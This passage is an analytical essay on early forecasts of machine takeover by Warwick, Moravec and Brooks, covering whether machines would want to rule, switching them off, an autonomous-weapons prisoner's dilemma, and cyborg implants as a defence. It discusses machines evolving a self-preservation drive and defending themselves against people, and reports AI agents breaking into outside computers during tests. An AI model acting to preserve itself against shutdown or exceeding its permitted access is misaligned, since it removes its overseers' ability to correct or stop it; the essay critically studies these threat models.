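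Andrew also thought that Warwick had compared the wrong opponents. Rebellious machines would face humans working with all the machines that remained loyal, rather than unaided human brains, and on this comparison Andrew found a takeover "rather less likely". If a hundred thousand computers turned against their owners, the owners could use millions of others to find and isolate them. This is probably the best objection to the argument about power, although it assumes that people can tell which machines are loyal. If the loyal machines run the same software as the rebels, they may soon develop the same fault.

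### Whether a machine would want to rule

A machine would need a reason to dominate people as well as the ability. In January 1997 Warwick told Nelson (1997), in *The rise of robo sapiens*, that nobody could control a robot of human intelligence because "it will decide it doesn't want to be ordered around". Clever teenagers often decide this, but they are descended from millions of generations of animals that had to look after themselves, and a machine is not. Donaldson objected that desire does not come automatically with intelligence. He thought people could program computers to be more obedient than any slave, and to consult a human about anything outside their assigned tasks.

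Warwick gives a better answer in his book than in his interview. As Andrew summarises it, the threat comes from machines with a goal of self-preservation, which might be designed into them or might evolve. The goal could evolve without anyone intending it. If machines copy themselves with small variations and people shut some of them down, the ones hardest to shut down will leave the most copies.

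The Prospect essay describes how an ordinary instruction could have a similar effect:

- Engineers instruct a computer system to repair itself.
- The system fixes the parts that have failed, and then scans for anything that might cause a failure later.
- The scan includes the people nearby, because they can interfere with its operation.
- The system begins to protect itself against those people, as if it had a motive of self-defence.

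Nobody gives the system a desire for power at any point. Andrew's own example of a machine with a built-in regard for self-preservation is the cruise missile. A cruise missile destroys itself on arrival, but it can only hit its target if nobody shoots it down on the way, so its designers have to make it good at surviving until then.

This answers Donaldson's point about desire, but a goal of self-preservation doesn't by itself lead to domination. The simplest way for a machine to stay switched on is to be useful. A bank is much less likely to shut down the system that handles all its payments than one that has started threatening the staff. Self-preservation therefore gives machines much more reason to make people depend on them than to build labour camps.

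### What the treatment of animals suggests

People treat different animals differently. Farmers control nearly everything about a cow's life, while most city dwellers ignore sparrows. Sailors and the animals they brought to Mauritius wiped out the dodo within about a century, although nobody intended to. The comparison with animals could therefore support a forecast of control, neglect or extinction, but Warwick's book mostly describes control.

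Control is the least convincing of these outcomes, because it takes a lot of work and people only do it when they want something in return. Farmers keep cows for milk and meat. In Warwick's scenario, machines keep humans to cross rough terrain and climb into irregular spaces. But machines clever enough to run the world could surely build a better climber than an underfed human with part of the brain removed. Farmers stopped breeding plough horses in large numbers when tractors became cheap.

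Neglect seems more likely, and it could be just as deadly. People destroy the homes of many insects when they build a road, without any hostility to them. Andrew observed that environmental damage could leave the Earth's surface, like outer space, better suited to machines than to people. He thought machines would still have an interest in restoring the planet's natural regulation, but might do so with tiny self-copying machines instead of plants and microbes. The air might then become unbreathable, because the machines in charge would not need to breathe.

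*Will AI cause extinction of humans*, a 2011 blog post, takes a more optimistic view of the same comparison. It argues that people try to save species from extinction and will probably stop eating animals once factories can produce a substitute for meat. It also argues that an intelligent being would not destroy life without a reason, because life takes time and resources to create. On this view, people destroy species through negligence or stupidity, so extremely intelligent machines would be the safest.

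There is some truth in this, since only humans set up nature reserves. But people only began to protect wildlife on a large scale after they had destroyed much of it, and protecting a species is different from protecting its members. A zoo can save a species with a few hundred animals. Machines that took the same attitude to humans might keep several thousand of them in pleasant surroundings and consider this a great success, even though billions of others died.

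The comparison also fits poorly with Warwick's view of machine minds. He insisted that machines would think differently from people and might have their own forms of consciousness and emotion. If so, it is strange to expect them to behave like human farmers. Andrew found a similar inconsistency in Warwick's claim that machines could be creative in music, because as long as humans are the judges, the claim seems to assume that machines share human tastes.

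The comparison works much better as a warning than as a forecast. Human beings show that very intelligent beings are not always kind to less intelligent ones. That was enough to support Warwick's claim in 1995, which was only that people could not rely on robots being kind. It does not support the detailed picture of 2050, because one species' behaviour is very little evidence about what an entirely different kind of mind would do.

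### Switching the machines off

In 1997 Warwick raised the objection that people can turn a machine off, and answered it by telling his readers to imagine trying to switch off the internet. He said this was impossible because the internet is too big and people depend on it too much. Swain reports that he also gave the computers running the stock market as an example.

Size and dependence are separate obstacles to switching machines off. The internet's size makes this technically difficult, because it consists of many networks with different owners and no single switch controls them all. Dependence makes switching machines off harmful even when it is easy. A hospital can simply unplug its computers, but patients may die if it does. Neither obstacle requires the machines to resist, so this part of Warwick's argument does not require them to have goals.

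The Prospect essay adds that somebody has to design and install a switch before anyone can use it. For the internet, people would first have to agree that there was a danger, and then decide which national or international body should have the power to cut everyone off. Anyone who dismisses the danger because "we can always switch it off" is therefore relying on a switch that nobody will build until people take the danger seriously.

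But the same essay contains an example that counts against Warwick. It describes the stock market crash of 1987, when computers sold shares because prices were falling, which made prices fall further and led other computers to sell. People stopped the damage by closing markets, even though the world economy depended on them, because the alternative looked worse. After the crash, American exchanges introduced automatic trading halts. Dependence on machines makes switching them off disruptive and leads people to wait longer than they should, but it does not make switching them off impossible.

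A takeover would be harder to stop than a crash if the machines gave no warning, or if the first disaster left nobody able to install a switch. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, which supports Warwick's claim that people can lose control of machines they have built. But both companies could still halt some of their tests and training, so these incidents do not show that people can no longer switch such systems off, or that the agents wanted to rule anyone.

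Donaldson advised never handing over full control. Warwick agreed, telling Salon that it would be "crazy and stupid" to let machines influence how the world runs, but he expected people to do it anyway. His clearest explanation of why is military.

### The military example

Warwick imagined a defence system that responds to an enemy attack by launching missiles or pilotless fighter planes, with no human involved. If the system were intelligent, it might decide to fire first, especially if the enemy had one that could do the same. The side with the more intelligent system would win, and war would become a chess game between machines "with humans as the pawns". A country that became nervous and switched its system off would be defenceless.

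His reasoning resembles Moravec's argument that no country could risk being the only one to stop developing technology, and a simple game illustrates it. Two rival countries each have an autonomous weapons system and must decide whether to leave it on. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to country A and the second is its value to country B. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Warwick, and only their order matters.

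| | B leaves its system on | B switches its system off |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves its system on** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **A switches its system off** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

If B leaves its system on, A gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by switching off. If B switches off, A gets 4 by leaving its system on and 3 by switching off. A is therefore better off leaving its system on whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. Both systems stay on and each country gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had switched off. This can happen even if neither government is stupid or aggressive. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

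The result depends on both governments thinking that defeat is worse than leaving two autonomous systems facing each other. Suppose they came to believe that leaving both systems on would probably end in a war nobody could stop, and valued that outcome at −5 instead of 1. If A then expected B to leave its system on, A would do better to switch off and accept 0. The trap would therefore be weaker if governments believed Warwick's warning, because switching off first would no longer always be a mistake. The situation would still be dangerous, since each government would hope that the other would back down first.

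The example is good evidence that people might give machines control over when a war starts and then be afraid to take it back. It is weaker evidence that machines would dominate people, because a system that fires too early in pursuit of its government's aims causes a catastrophe without governing anyone. Andrew made a similar distinction when he wrote that Warwick was "jumping the gun" in predicting a deliberate takeover, but that machines could speed people towards several kinds of disaster. One of his examples was the use of machines in human conflicts, which would break any rule against harming people from the start.

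According to the publisher's description, Warwick's *March of the Machines* calls for an urgent "anti-proliferation treaty". In the original version of the game, both countries would switch off their systems if a treaty reliably took 2 points from any country that left its system on. If B switched off, A would get 2 instead of 4 for leaving its system on, and 3 for switching off. If B left its system on, A would get −1 for doing the same and 0 for switching off.

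In practice, cheating would be hard to catch. Inspectors can count missiles, but checking whether a missile's software waits for a human order is much harder, and a government could change the software as soon as the inspectors left.

A treaty is a sensible response to the danger Warwick described, but only if people can choose a different future. That condition fits what he said in 1995, when he spoke of a possibility, much better than what he wrote in 1997, when he told his readers that their reign was nearly over. By 1999 he was telling Salon that the best hope was to connect machine intelligence to the human brain, and that it was "a race against time".

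## Becoming a cyborg as a defence against machines

Warwick's proposal to connect human brains to machines would turn people into cyborgs, humans with technology joined to the body or nervous system. He also experimented on himself, twice having doctors implant electronics in his left arm. He came to present both operations as steps towards keeping humans in charge.

### When the remedy appeared

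Warwick does not seem to have moved directly from discovering the danger to building an escape from it. In 1995 he mentioned adding power to human brains only in passing, and in his Times Higher article of March 1997 he offered no escape. He compared humanity to a company that spends its assets without developing new products, and wrote that "bankruptcy is the only conclusion".

The publisher's description of the book Warwick brought out that week mentioned a political remedy, the anti-proliferation treaty. Andrew, who reviewed the revised edition at length, mentioned no proposal to augment people. In May 2001 Molloy quoted another member of an online discussion list, who had read the same edition and reported that Warwick "doesn't buy into" uploading or "machine enhanced human" scenarios. One reader's summary is weak evidence, but it agrees with the review and the publisher's description.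 The 1997 book therefore probably offered a political remedy and not the cyborg one.

Even Warwick's first implant began as research rather than as a defence against machines. The Independent's *Professor has world's first silicon chip implant* reported that he wanted to study how computers could run intelligent buildings. In December 1998, three months after Warwick had the implant taken out, Swain described it and the warning about machines in the same profile without connecting them. Warwick was then mostly excited about reading thoughts, which he called "telepathy, but for real". But in 1999 he told Salon that he was working on implants "with a view to maybe save the world".

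The remedy thus became central only after Warwick's implant. Perhaps the experience persuaded him, since he told Swain that he had felt joined to the computer like a Siamese twin and that losing the chip was like losing a friend. A less charitable explanation is that he was planning a second operation and needed a better reason for it than being able to open doors.

From then on he rarely treated the human body as something to preserve. In *Cyborg 1.0*, an article for Wired, Warwick (2000) called being born human "an accident of fate" that people have the power to change. According to its publisher, *I, Cyborg*, his 2002 account of the experiments, investigated whether technology could save people from obsolescence. Motherboard's *The Cyborg Kevin Warwick Is the World's First Human Robot Hybrid* described him as certain that without upgrading, humans would fall behind their robots "or worse".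 A notice from BCS Edinburgh, a branch of the British Computer Society, for a talk he gave in 2001 was more cautious. It promised control of machines "no matter how intelligent they are", but then asked whether implants would really provide the answer.

### The 1998 transponder

On 24 August 1998 a doctor named George Boulos inserted a glass capsule into Warwick's upper left arm and closed the cut with a couple of stitches. Warwick's *Upgrading Humans via Implants* (2008) gives its size as 22 mm long and 4 mm across. The capsule held a microchip and an antenna but no battery. When he walked past a coil carrying a current, the antenna picked up enough power to transmit a fixed number by radio. A computer recognised the number, opened doors, switched on lights and greeted him with "Hello Professor Warwick". The team chose the upper arm so that he could wave it about if the signal was too weak.

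Sterilising the capsule was harder than inserting it. According to Swain, a chip exploded in boiling water and acid did not work, so Warwick heated the capsule in an oven and took antibiotics. He kept the capsule implanted for nine days.

*Human enhancement through the lens of experimental and speculative neurotechnologies* (2019) points out that the capsule had no connection to his nervous system. It could not detect his thoughts or even his finger movements, or send him any information. The computer would still have said hello to Professor Warwick if somebody else had carried the capsule through the door.

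In *Dreaming of Cyborgs, Sex, and Catastrophe*, the literary scholar Otto (2008) asked why the device needed to be inside the body, when holding it in the hand would surely have the same effects. Warwick's answer was that nobody can lose or forget an implant, and it is harder to steal than a smart card. That is an advantage for a key, but it has nothing to do with human intelligence, and Warwick was describing much more than a key when he told Salon, "When you are linking your brain up like that, you change who you are."

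### The 2002 electrode array

The second implant did connect to his nerves. On 14 March 2002 the neurosurgeon Peter Teddy led a two-hour operation at the Radcliffe Infirmary in Oxford. The University of Reading's *Implant to help research into treatment of spinal injuries* (2002) announced the operation as medical research. The surgeons used air pressure to drive an array 4 mm square, with 100 electrodes each 1.5 mm long, into the median nerve just below Warwick's left wrist. Wires ran under the skin of his forearm to an external terminal that the team could plug into a computer.

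The array stayed in for 96 days. Warwick, Gasson and colleagues (2003), in *The application of implant technology for cybernetic systems*, reported the results in the Archives of Neurology. In the most elaborate test, he controlled a robot hand and felt what it was doing:

- Warwick moves his own hand, and the array picks up the signals in his nerve.
- A computer translates them into commands, and the robot hand copies the movement.
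- Sensors on the robot hand measure its grip.
- The computer sends pulses of current back into his nerve, and the pulses become more frequent as the grip tightens.

Blindfolded, he used these pulses to grip an object with the right amount of force. He also controlled the hand over the internet from New York while it was in Reading, 3,400 miles away according to Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters*. In another test, he chose the direction of an electric wheelchair by opening and closing his own hand.

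A further experiment gave Warwick a sense that humans do not have. The team fixed ultrasonic sensors to a baseball cap and sent their output into his nerve as pulses, which sped up as an object came closer and reached their maximum rate at 30 cm. Warwick (2007) recalled that his brain took about six weeks to recognise the pulses, after which he needed only five or six minutes to learn to use the new sense. He could then walk blindfolded around a cluttered laboratory, though more slowly than usual, and he took fright when somebody moved a board quickly towards him.

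This is the best evidence that an implant can augment a healthy person, but it doesn't show that the person needs an implant. Warwick accepted that engineers could convert such signals into something people can already see, and a car's parking sensors give the driver much the same information by beeping.

The team found no infection and no loss of feeling or movement in the hand, and removed the array because the connection through the skin was wearing out. These safety results are useful, but they come from a single volunteer who also helped to run the study. The researchers also made simpler use of the nerve signals than the robot hand might suggest. *On the viability of implantable electrodes* (2012), a review of methods for controlling artificial limbs, notes that they used the recordings only for threshold detection, in which a computer checks whether a signal has risen above a set level.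 This is enough to open and close a hand or steer a wheelchair, but falls far short of reading thoughts.

### Linking two nervous systems

On 10 June 2002 Warwick connected his nervous system to his wife Irena's. Warwick (2007) described needle electrodes pushed into her nerve. Otto wrote that she had an array like her husband's, but Warwick was in a better position to know. When she moved her hand three times, he felt three pulses. Signals also went from him to her, though Otto notes a gap of several minutes between the two directions.

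In *I, Cyborg*, as Otto quotes it, Warwick describes the pulse as "deliciously sexy". He shouted "Yes!" each time he felt one and guessed that Irena was having fun, but he admits in the same book that she was in pain. The link transmitted the number of her hand movements but not how she felt, although he had told Salon in 1999 that he hoped to record and replay emotions.

In 2006 Warwick called the experiment the first purely electronic communication "from brain to brain". Giulio Ruffini, who ran another brain-to-brain experiment, rejected this description because the signals went through the nerves of the arm and depended on a moving hand, according to Defense One's *Actual Telepathy Is One Step Closer to the Battlefield* (2014). Ruffini was right about what the experiment showed. Warwick, Gasson and colleagues (2004) had been more careful in their technical report, *Thought communication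 and control*, than Warwick was in his later remarks. They called the experiment "a first step towards thought communication", which would require implants in the central nervous systems of both people.

The table compares what the 2002 implant achieved with what Warwick expected from later ones.

| Ability | Result in 2002 | What Warwick expected later |
|---|---|---|
| Senses | One man judged distances by ultrasound | Infrared, ultraviolet and X-ray senses |
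| Communication | A couple sent pulses between nerves in their arms | Communication by thought alone |
| Memory and reasoning | The team did not test these | Better memory, and thinking in many dimensions |

Warwick called the expected benefits "potential, yet realistic". Otto thought them badly out of proportion to Warwick's "rather mundane results", and found it hard to see how an ultrasonic cap could lead to a better memory. This is a serious gap for Warwick's purposes, because he feared that machines would be more intelligent than people, and a defence against that depends on improving memory and reasoning rather than the senses.

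### From nerve signals to human control

The case for becoming a cyborg can be set out in four steps:

1. Nerves can exchange signals with computers.
2. With a good enough connection, a person could use a machine's intelligence as part of their own.
3. Such a person would be at least as capable as any machine working alone.
4. Therefore, humans can stay in control of machines.

Warwick's experiments established that nerves can exchange signals with computers. They did very little to support the rest.

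One problem is how little information the connection can carry. When Irena moved her hand, her husband either felt a pulse or didn't, which is one bit. If she moved it once a second, the link carried about one bit per second. Someone who types 40 words a minute presses more than three keys a second and chooses each from about thirty, which comes to roughly 16 bits per second. The Warwicks could have communicated much faster by email. Ruffini's system, which needed no surgery, was slower than theirs. Lab Online's *A meeting of the minds* gave the system's speed as two bits per minute, or 70 minutes for a word.

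Warwick expected direct links to be better than speech because speaking is laborious. The brain's electrical signals become pressure waves in the air, and a microphone then has to turn them back into electricity. But conversation is slow because people need time to decide what to say and to work out what the other person meant. Both take far longer than the hundredth of a second or so that sound needs to cross a room, and a wire between two brains would not obviously speed up either.

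A slow connection might still be enough for control. The captain of an oil tanker can direct the ship with a few words because the crew understands and obeys orders. Someone could similarly direct a very intelligent machine with a few words if it was obedient, but then a keyboard would do just as well as an implant. If the machine was not obedient, it is hard to see how connecting it to a human nervous system would make people safer. Warwick needs a reason to think an implant would make a disobedient machine obey, and his experiments do not provide one, since the machines he connected to his arm had no aims of their own.

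Warwick could reply that the machine would no longer be a separate thing that might disobey. In BBVA OpenMind's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and Cybernetics*, he wrote that what matters is "the overall final system", and a cyborg is one system rather than a person giving orders to a computer. But the same conflict could arise within the cyborg, and this reply doesn't settle which part would prevail if the human part wanted peace and the machine part calculated that war would be better.

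Warwick's example of an intelligent brain implant is not reassuring on this point. Doctors already treated Parkinson's disease with deep-brain stimulators, which send electrical pulses into the brain. Warwick was working on a version that would predict a tremor several seconds ahead and prevent it. Its job, he wrote, was "to out-think the human brain" and block what the brain would otherwise do. Patients want to be rid of their tremors, so overriding part of the brain helps them. But the same design could override something the patient cared about. Warwick added, presumably as a joke, that it might help with slimming "or in controlling a spouse". If so, control of a cyborg might belong to whoever had access to the settings, rather than to its human or machine part.

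Speed also conflicts with control. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine takes a thousandth of a second to make a decision and a person takes one second to approve it. The table shows how long 1,000 decisions take when made one after another.

| Arrangement | Time for 1,000 decisions | Decisions a human approves |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 1 second | 0 |
| Human approves every decision | Almost 17 minutes | 1,000 |
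| Human approves one decision in 1,000 | 2 seconds | 1 |

A cyborg whose human part approves everything would be about a thousand times slower than its rival. It could nearly catch up if the human part approved only one decision in a thousand, but the machine part would then make the other 999. This matters most in cases like Warwick's military example. Governments that took the decision to fire away from humans to save time would have the same reason to take it away from the human part of a cyborg.

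The best answer to this is that implants might speed up human thought, so that the human part no longer holds the system back. Nothing in principle rules this out. But Warwick also held that a brain has little room to grow, while people can keep adding to a machine. On his own view, a cyborg that keeps pace with the machines must become more and more machine, and the human part will contribute less each year. It might end up like one of Moravec's patients, whose surgeon has replaced the brain with a computer. The patient could have a good life, but it is hard to call this humans staying in control "no matter how intelligent" machines become.

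### Implants in 2025 and 2026

On the timetable Warwick gave in 1999, people needed a working defence by some point between 2019 and 2029.

Implants have improved. In 1998, as Swain reported, scientists at Emory University in Atlanta had only just put electrodes into a disabled patient's brain so that he could move a cursor. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, now makes a brain implant with 1,024 electrodes. It first implanted the device in a person in January 2024 and said in September 2025 that 12 people had received one. The recipients had severe paralysis and used the implant to operate computers.

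Implants in the nerves of the arm have improved too. *Enhanced sensory perception and myoelectric control* (2025) describes a system for a person who had lost a hand. It has 64 channels for stimulating three nerves in the upper arm and 16 for recording from muscles. It communicates wirelessly, so it avoids the wires through the skin that ended Warwick's experiment after three months.

All these devices are meant to restore lost abilities. Warwick disputed this classification. In 2008 he argued that a paralysed patient who moves a cursor with neural signals alone has an ability that "no normal human possesses". That is true of the method, but a healthy person can move the cursor with a mouse. An implant's value as a defence against machines depends on whether it lets people do something they could not do before, and above all on whether it helps them think. None of these implants makes a healthy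 person more intelligent.

The medical work is still relevant to Warwick's project, because surgeons are unlikely to operate on healthy brains until they have had long experience with patients. But learning to restore movement does not by itself show engineers how to raise intelligence. Moving a cursor takes only a few simple commands, which the patient's brain can already produce. To improve someone's reasoning, engineers would have to know how the brain represents an argument and how to add to it without disturbing the rest.

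### Moravec's distrust of augmented people

Moravec thought that if engineers solved all these problems and implants made people as intelligent as any machine, matters would get worse. In 1999 he argued that engineers can build robots to obey the law, whereas augmented people "can't be trusted".

In Moravec's plan for robot companies, people would write the law into the module that sets a company's goals. Nobody can do this to a human being, who is born with fear, ambition and a tendency to favour relatives. Making a person a thousand times more intelligent would not remove these motives, but it would make the person far harder to restrain. For this reason, Moravec thought that people who turned themselves into machines were too dangerous to stay on Earth.

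Warwick's 1997 example supports this, since he expected ordinary people to drop his superhuman into the Thames. Two years later he recommended that people turn themselves into something similar. He never explained why a superhuman made by surgery would protect people when one born that way would threaten them.

Warwick's argument has some merit. People have thousands of years of experience with human motives, and most humans care at least a little about other humans, whereas a machine might not care at all. But laws, courts and elections work mainly because no individual is much stronger than everyone else put together, and augmentation on this scale would remove that protection.

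Moravec's comparison also depends on engineers being able to build law-abiding robots, and he has since come to doubt that people can constrain modern neural networks with code. If he is right, robots can't be trusted either. This weakens his case for preferring robots, but it doesn't make augmented people any safer.

### People without implants

Warwick did not think that everyone would become a cyborg. In a 2008 article he asked whether research into brain enhancement should continue if it might leave people without implants "subservient to their intellectual (implanted) superiors". He ended the article by asking what would be wrong with humans being "left behind as some kind of sub-species", and whether readers who could be enhanced would mind "witnessing the funeral of humankind".

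He put all these points as questions, perhaps to provoke, but his argument from the way people treat animals already suggests an answer. If it is a good reason to fear intelligent machines, it is an equally good reason for ordinary people to fear intelligent cyborgs. Becoming a cyborg would protect those who did it but leave everyone else in the same danger.

Ordinary people might even be worse off under cyborgs than under machines. Machines might have no use for humans, but cyborgs would start out with human appetites, including a taste for status and servants. They might also care about their unaugmented parents and friends, at least for a generation or so. Warwick was not sure this would last. He told Salon that a cyborg's "values and judgment will change", and in 2008 he suggested that enhanced people might have different moral values from humans. If they do, being descended from humans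 will not guarantee that they treat humans well, any more than it did for Moravec's robots.

The problem would disappear if everybody had an implant, but brain surgery is expensive and risky, and some people would refuse it even if it were free. The first people to have it could use their advantage to get the next improvement before anyone else. People who wanted to stay as they were might then accept surgery only for fear of falling behind, in which case the defence against machines would have taken away much of the freedom it was supposed to protect. Warwick's treaty, if governments could enforce it, would at least have covered people who wanted no surgery. Brooks also expected flesh and machinery to merge, according to Times Higher Education's *Now monkeys control robots*, but without anyone having to plan it as a defence.

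## Brooks: people will merge with machines before robots can replace them

Brooks expected people to become part machine for everyday reasons, such as hearing better or passing an exam, and he thought the danger from robots would disappear along the way. His 2000 essay for Edge was an answer to a question that reporters always asked him: would very smart robots decide that people were useless and take over? Brooks reasoned as follows:

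1. People already accept machines in their bodies to replace what they have lost.
2. Competition and custom will spread these machines from patients to healthy people.
3. People altered in this way will stay a step ahead of robots that have no human part.
4. Therefore, robots will never take over from humanity, because there will be no separate humanity to take over from.

The essay's two reasons not to worry are hard to reconcile. The first is that there will be no "us" for the robots to replace. The second is that robot-people will be ahead of pure robots, which assumes that there will still be two groups. Brooks needs the second reason because pure robots that became more capable than robot-people could replace them, just as they could have replaced unaltered humans.

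### From patients to exam candidates

Brooks began with machines that people already used. Thousands of formerly deaf people could hear through cochlear implants, which send electrical signals to the nerves of the inner ear. Surgeons had started trials of retina chips for some kinds of blindness. Brooks also described waiting for a lift when a researcher from his own laboratory, who had lost both legs, stepped out. The man was a prototype robot from the knees down, with metal shafts, batteries, small computers and loose wiring in plain view.

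These people were all replacing something they had lost, so Brooks had to explain why healthy people would get implants. His main example was the SAT, the American university admissions test. He expected that examiners would soon have to stop children from switching on implanted internet connections during the test. Soon after, he thought, a child without an implant would have almost no chance on a new internet version of the test.

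The example works because students compete for university places. Suppose 1,000 students apply for 100 places, and the 100 who get implants win them all. The other 900 now have a strong reason to get implants too, even if they would rather nobody had them. Once all 1,000 have implants, there are still only 100 places, but anyone who has their implant removed will probably not get a place.

Brooks also mentioned that the Olympics ban athletes who take steroids, which suggests that competition need not make implants spread. Athletes compete at least as hard as students do, yet sports officials have kept the ban for decades. Examiners could ban implants too, as they already ban phones.

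Brooks also thought fashion would lead people to merge with machines. In Salon's *Flesh, robots and God* (2002), he recalled telling his children that they could rebel against him with a tongue stud, but that their own children would get wireless internet implants and message their friends while pretending to listen. He accepted that customs would differ between countries, noting in the Edge essay that organ transplants were routine in the United States and unacceptable in Japan.

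Michael Dertouzos, who ran another computing laboratory at MIT, did not believe that healthy people would want brain implants. In *Brain Implants* (1999), he called them a "lousy idea" and argued that people might have plastic surgery for silly reasons but would think twice about tampering with the body's core. In the mailing-list thread *Brain Implants & Technology Predictions*, one poster told an MIT scientist with a similar opinion that nobody would survive the coming competition without the fast communication that implants would provide.

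The best evidence for Brooks is laser eye surgery. Glasses work well, yet people who could have kept wearing them choose surgery. But laser surgery leaves no device in the body and doesn't require opening the skull. An internet implant would also have to be much better than any device people can carry in a pocket.

In his 2003 MIT Technology Review column *Toward a Brain-Internet Link*, Brooks described brushing his teeth while trying to remember who had made "La Bamba" a hit. The computer he could use to search Google was downstairs, and his mouth was too full of toothpaste to question a computer aloud. He wanted a wireless connection in his head that would make him feel as though the name "Ritchie Valens" had just occurred to him. He thought that by 2020 ordinary people might be comfortable with such implants.

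Brooks had some evidence that the technology for merging people with machines existed. Researchers in Brooklyn had put electrodes into the area of a rat's brain that receives signals from its whiskers. When a laptop stimulated one side, the rat felt as if it had brushed against an obstacle, and it turned. A second implant stimulated the rat's pleasure centres to make it climb steep slopes. Brooks also expected money for the technology to come from the American military, which wanted direct neural control of machines, and from ageing baby boomers, who would demand repairs to their failing nerves.

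Brooks's forecast for 2020 was wrong, although he had only said "might". In 2025, Neuralink's implant was still only in people with severe paralysis. By then, people could type a question into a phone with one hand while brushing their teeth with the other. Competition did push people to adopt the technology, as Brooks expected, but they did not need implants to use it.

### Taking over from ourselves

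*Flesh and Machines* added genetics to the argument. *Fast, Cheap, and Out of Control*, a page of notes on a Stanford University website, quotes a passage near the end of the book in which Brooks expects people to redesign their bodies as freely as they now redesign machines. They could then match any robot. He wrote that "we will be taking over from ourselves", so people need not worry about robots taking over.

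Genetic changes could in principle do more than implants, because an implant adds a part to an existing brain while genes influence how the whole brain grows. But if scientists alter an embryo, they have to wait about twenty years for the adult. Brooks wrote elsewhere in the book that computer power had doubled every eighteen months to two years. Even at the slower rate, it would grow about a thousandfold in that time. Doctors could change adults' genes without this wait, but an adult's brain has already grown.

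The word "ourselves" also covers two different cases. A woman who replaces her own legs is still the same woman, but parents who redesign an embryo are choosing for somebody else. If the changes are as profound as Brooks expected, their child may have less in common with them than any child has had with its parents before. Redesigning an embryo is therefore closer to Moravec's idea of a handover to descendants than to the example of the researcher in the lift.

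### The claim that people are already machines

Brooks's deeper reason for thinking that flesh and machinery could combine was that he saw no fundamental difference between them. He argued that a human body is a mass of molecules that interact according to the rules of physics and chemistry. By "machine" he meant a collection of parts that follow rules, and nothing else, though he admitted that he chose the word partly "to perhaps brutalize the reader a little". He claimed that people were more complex than Genghis, his six-legged walking robot, in quantity but not in quality.

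He used the claim to argue that a robot could have real feelings:

- If engineers built an exact copy of a living person out of the same kinds of matter, the copy would have emotions and would surely be conscious.
- The copy need not be exact, since every new baby differs from everyone before it and still grows up to think and feel.
- Engineers could therefore keep making changes, and might eventually build something from silicon and steel that works as a human does.
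- Nobody could deny that it had emotions just because it was a machine, since people are machines too.

This resembles Moravec's story of the surgeon who replaces a brain piece by piece, and it has the same weakness, because many small changes can add up to a large one. But Brooks argued that a new machine could feel, while Moravec argued that an existing person could survive inside a machine. Brooks doubted Moravec's idea. He told Salon that a person's consciousness might be tied so closely to their own brain that nobody could move it into a machine for the next three or four hundred years. He expected people to add machinery to their living bodies rather than leave those bodies behind.

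*The Mere Assertions of Rodney Brooks*, a chapter in a book by one of his critics, accuses him of making claims without supporting them. Brooks had partly conceded the point. He wrote that the debate came down to "core sets of unshakable beliefs", and that he himself believed people were machines. He criticised Roger Penrose and the philosopher David Chalmers for proposing, without data, that consciousness needs an extra ingredient. A few pages later he proposed a missing principle of his own, and acknowledged that he had no data for it either.

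If Brooks was right that people are machines, merger is conceivable, because a manufactured part that follows the right rules could take over the work of a living one, even in the brain. But this does not show that merger will happen. A car and a washing machine are both machines, and nobody expects them to combine. Whether people merge with their technology depends on surgery, cost and what people want, and we can't infer any of these from the claim that people are machines.

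If a brain is a machine, people could merge with robots, but engineers may also one day build a better brain without using any human parts. Robots could then overtake people, and Moravec and Warwick both relied on this second possibility.

### From a pacemaker to a linked computer

According to Quional, in *Book Review*, the closing message of *Flesh and Machines* is that "the distinction between us and robots is going to disappear." Brooks did not specify a point at which this would happen, and his examples range from devices that hardly change a person to devices that might change everything. The table orders several cases, the last of which goes beyond anything he described.

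| Person | What the machine does | Who decides what the person does | Use against a more intelligent robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker wearer | Keeps the heart beating regularly | The wearer | None |
| Cochlear implant user | Turns sound into nerve signals | The user | None |
| The researcher with robotic legs | Walks | The researcher | Very little |
| Student with an internet implant | Supplies facts as if from memory | The student, relying on those facts | Some |
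| Person whose linked computer does most of the deciding | Chooses goals and plans | Mostly the computer | Perhaps a great deal |

A pacemaker wearer is still human, but would be no better placed than anyone else if robots tried to take over. In the last case, the person might keep up with a robot, but only because a computer does nearly everything a robot's computer would do. If the computer decided to move to another city and the human body went along, it would be odd to say that a human being had stayed ahead of the machines. Only the first three cases existed when Brooks wrote, and in those the person remains in charge but gains little or no protection.

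The internet implant is the hardest to judge. Someone who looks up a singer on a phone knows where the answer came from and can doubt it. With the implant Brooks imagined, the name would pop into the user's head. Whoever ran the server could put a false name there, or a false opinion of a politician, and it might feel like the user's own memory. The user would still make the decisions, but somebody else could greatly influence those decisions.

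A gradual series of cases between people and robots does not show that the distinction will disappear. Noon is different from midnight even though there is no exact moment when day becomes night. In 2100 there might be many people with machine parts, alongside millions of unaltered humans and millions of robots with no living tissue. Brooks expected some cultures to accept the changes later than others. Nearly everybody would have to change, including those who had refused, before there was no "us" left.

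### Whether altered people would stay ahead

*I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot* (2008) contains Brooks's clearest explanation of why altered people would stay ahead of robots. He wrote the essay for *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), a special report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He argued that people would put the technology used to build robots into their own heads and bodies. The idea is appealing because a person with all of a robot's technology and a human brain as well seems bound to be ahead.

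But the technology would have to reach people as fast as it reaches robots. A robot's owner can replace its computer in an afternoon, while a new brain implant needs years of safety trials, a surgeon, and a patient willing to have another operation.

A simple calculation illustrates why this matters, though the numbers are made up, not Brooks's, and nobody can really measure ability on a single scale. Suppose altered people start out 16 times as capable as robots, but robots double in capability every two years, while altered people, who have to wait for surgery, double every four.

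| Years from the start | Robots | Altered people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16 |
| 8 | 16 | 64 |
| 16 | 256 | 256 |
| 24 | 4,096 | 1,024 |

The robots catch up after 16 years, and eight years later they are four times as capable as the people. If altered people began 32 times as capable instead of 16, the robots would still catch up after 20 years, only four years later. To stay ahead for good, people have to improve at least as fast as robots.

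Brooks could reply that the two rates would be the same, because both groups would use the same technology. But if every advance reached people ten years after it reached robots, and computers doubled in power every two years, a robot's computer would always be 32 times as powerful as the one in a person's head. The human brain would have to make up the difference in power, which would get harder every year because the difference would keep growing while the brain stayed the same.

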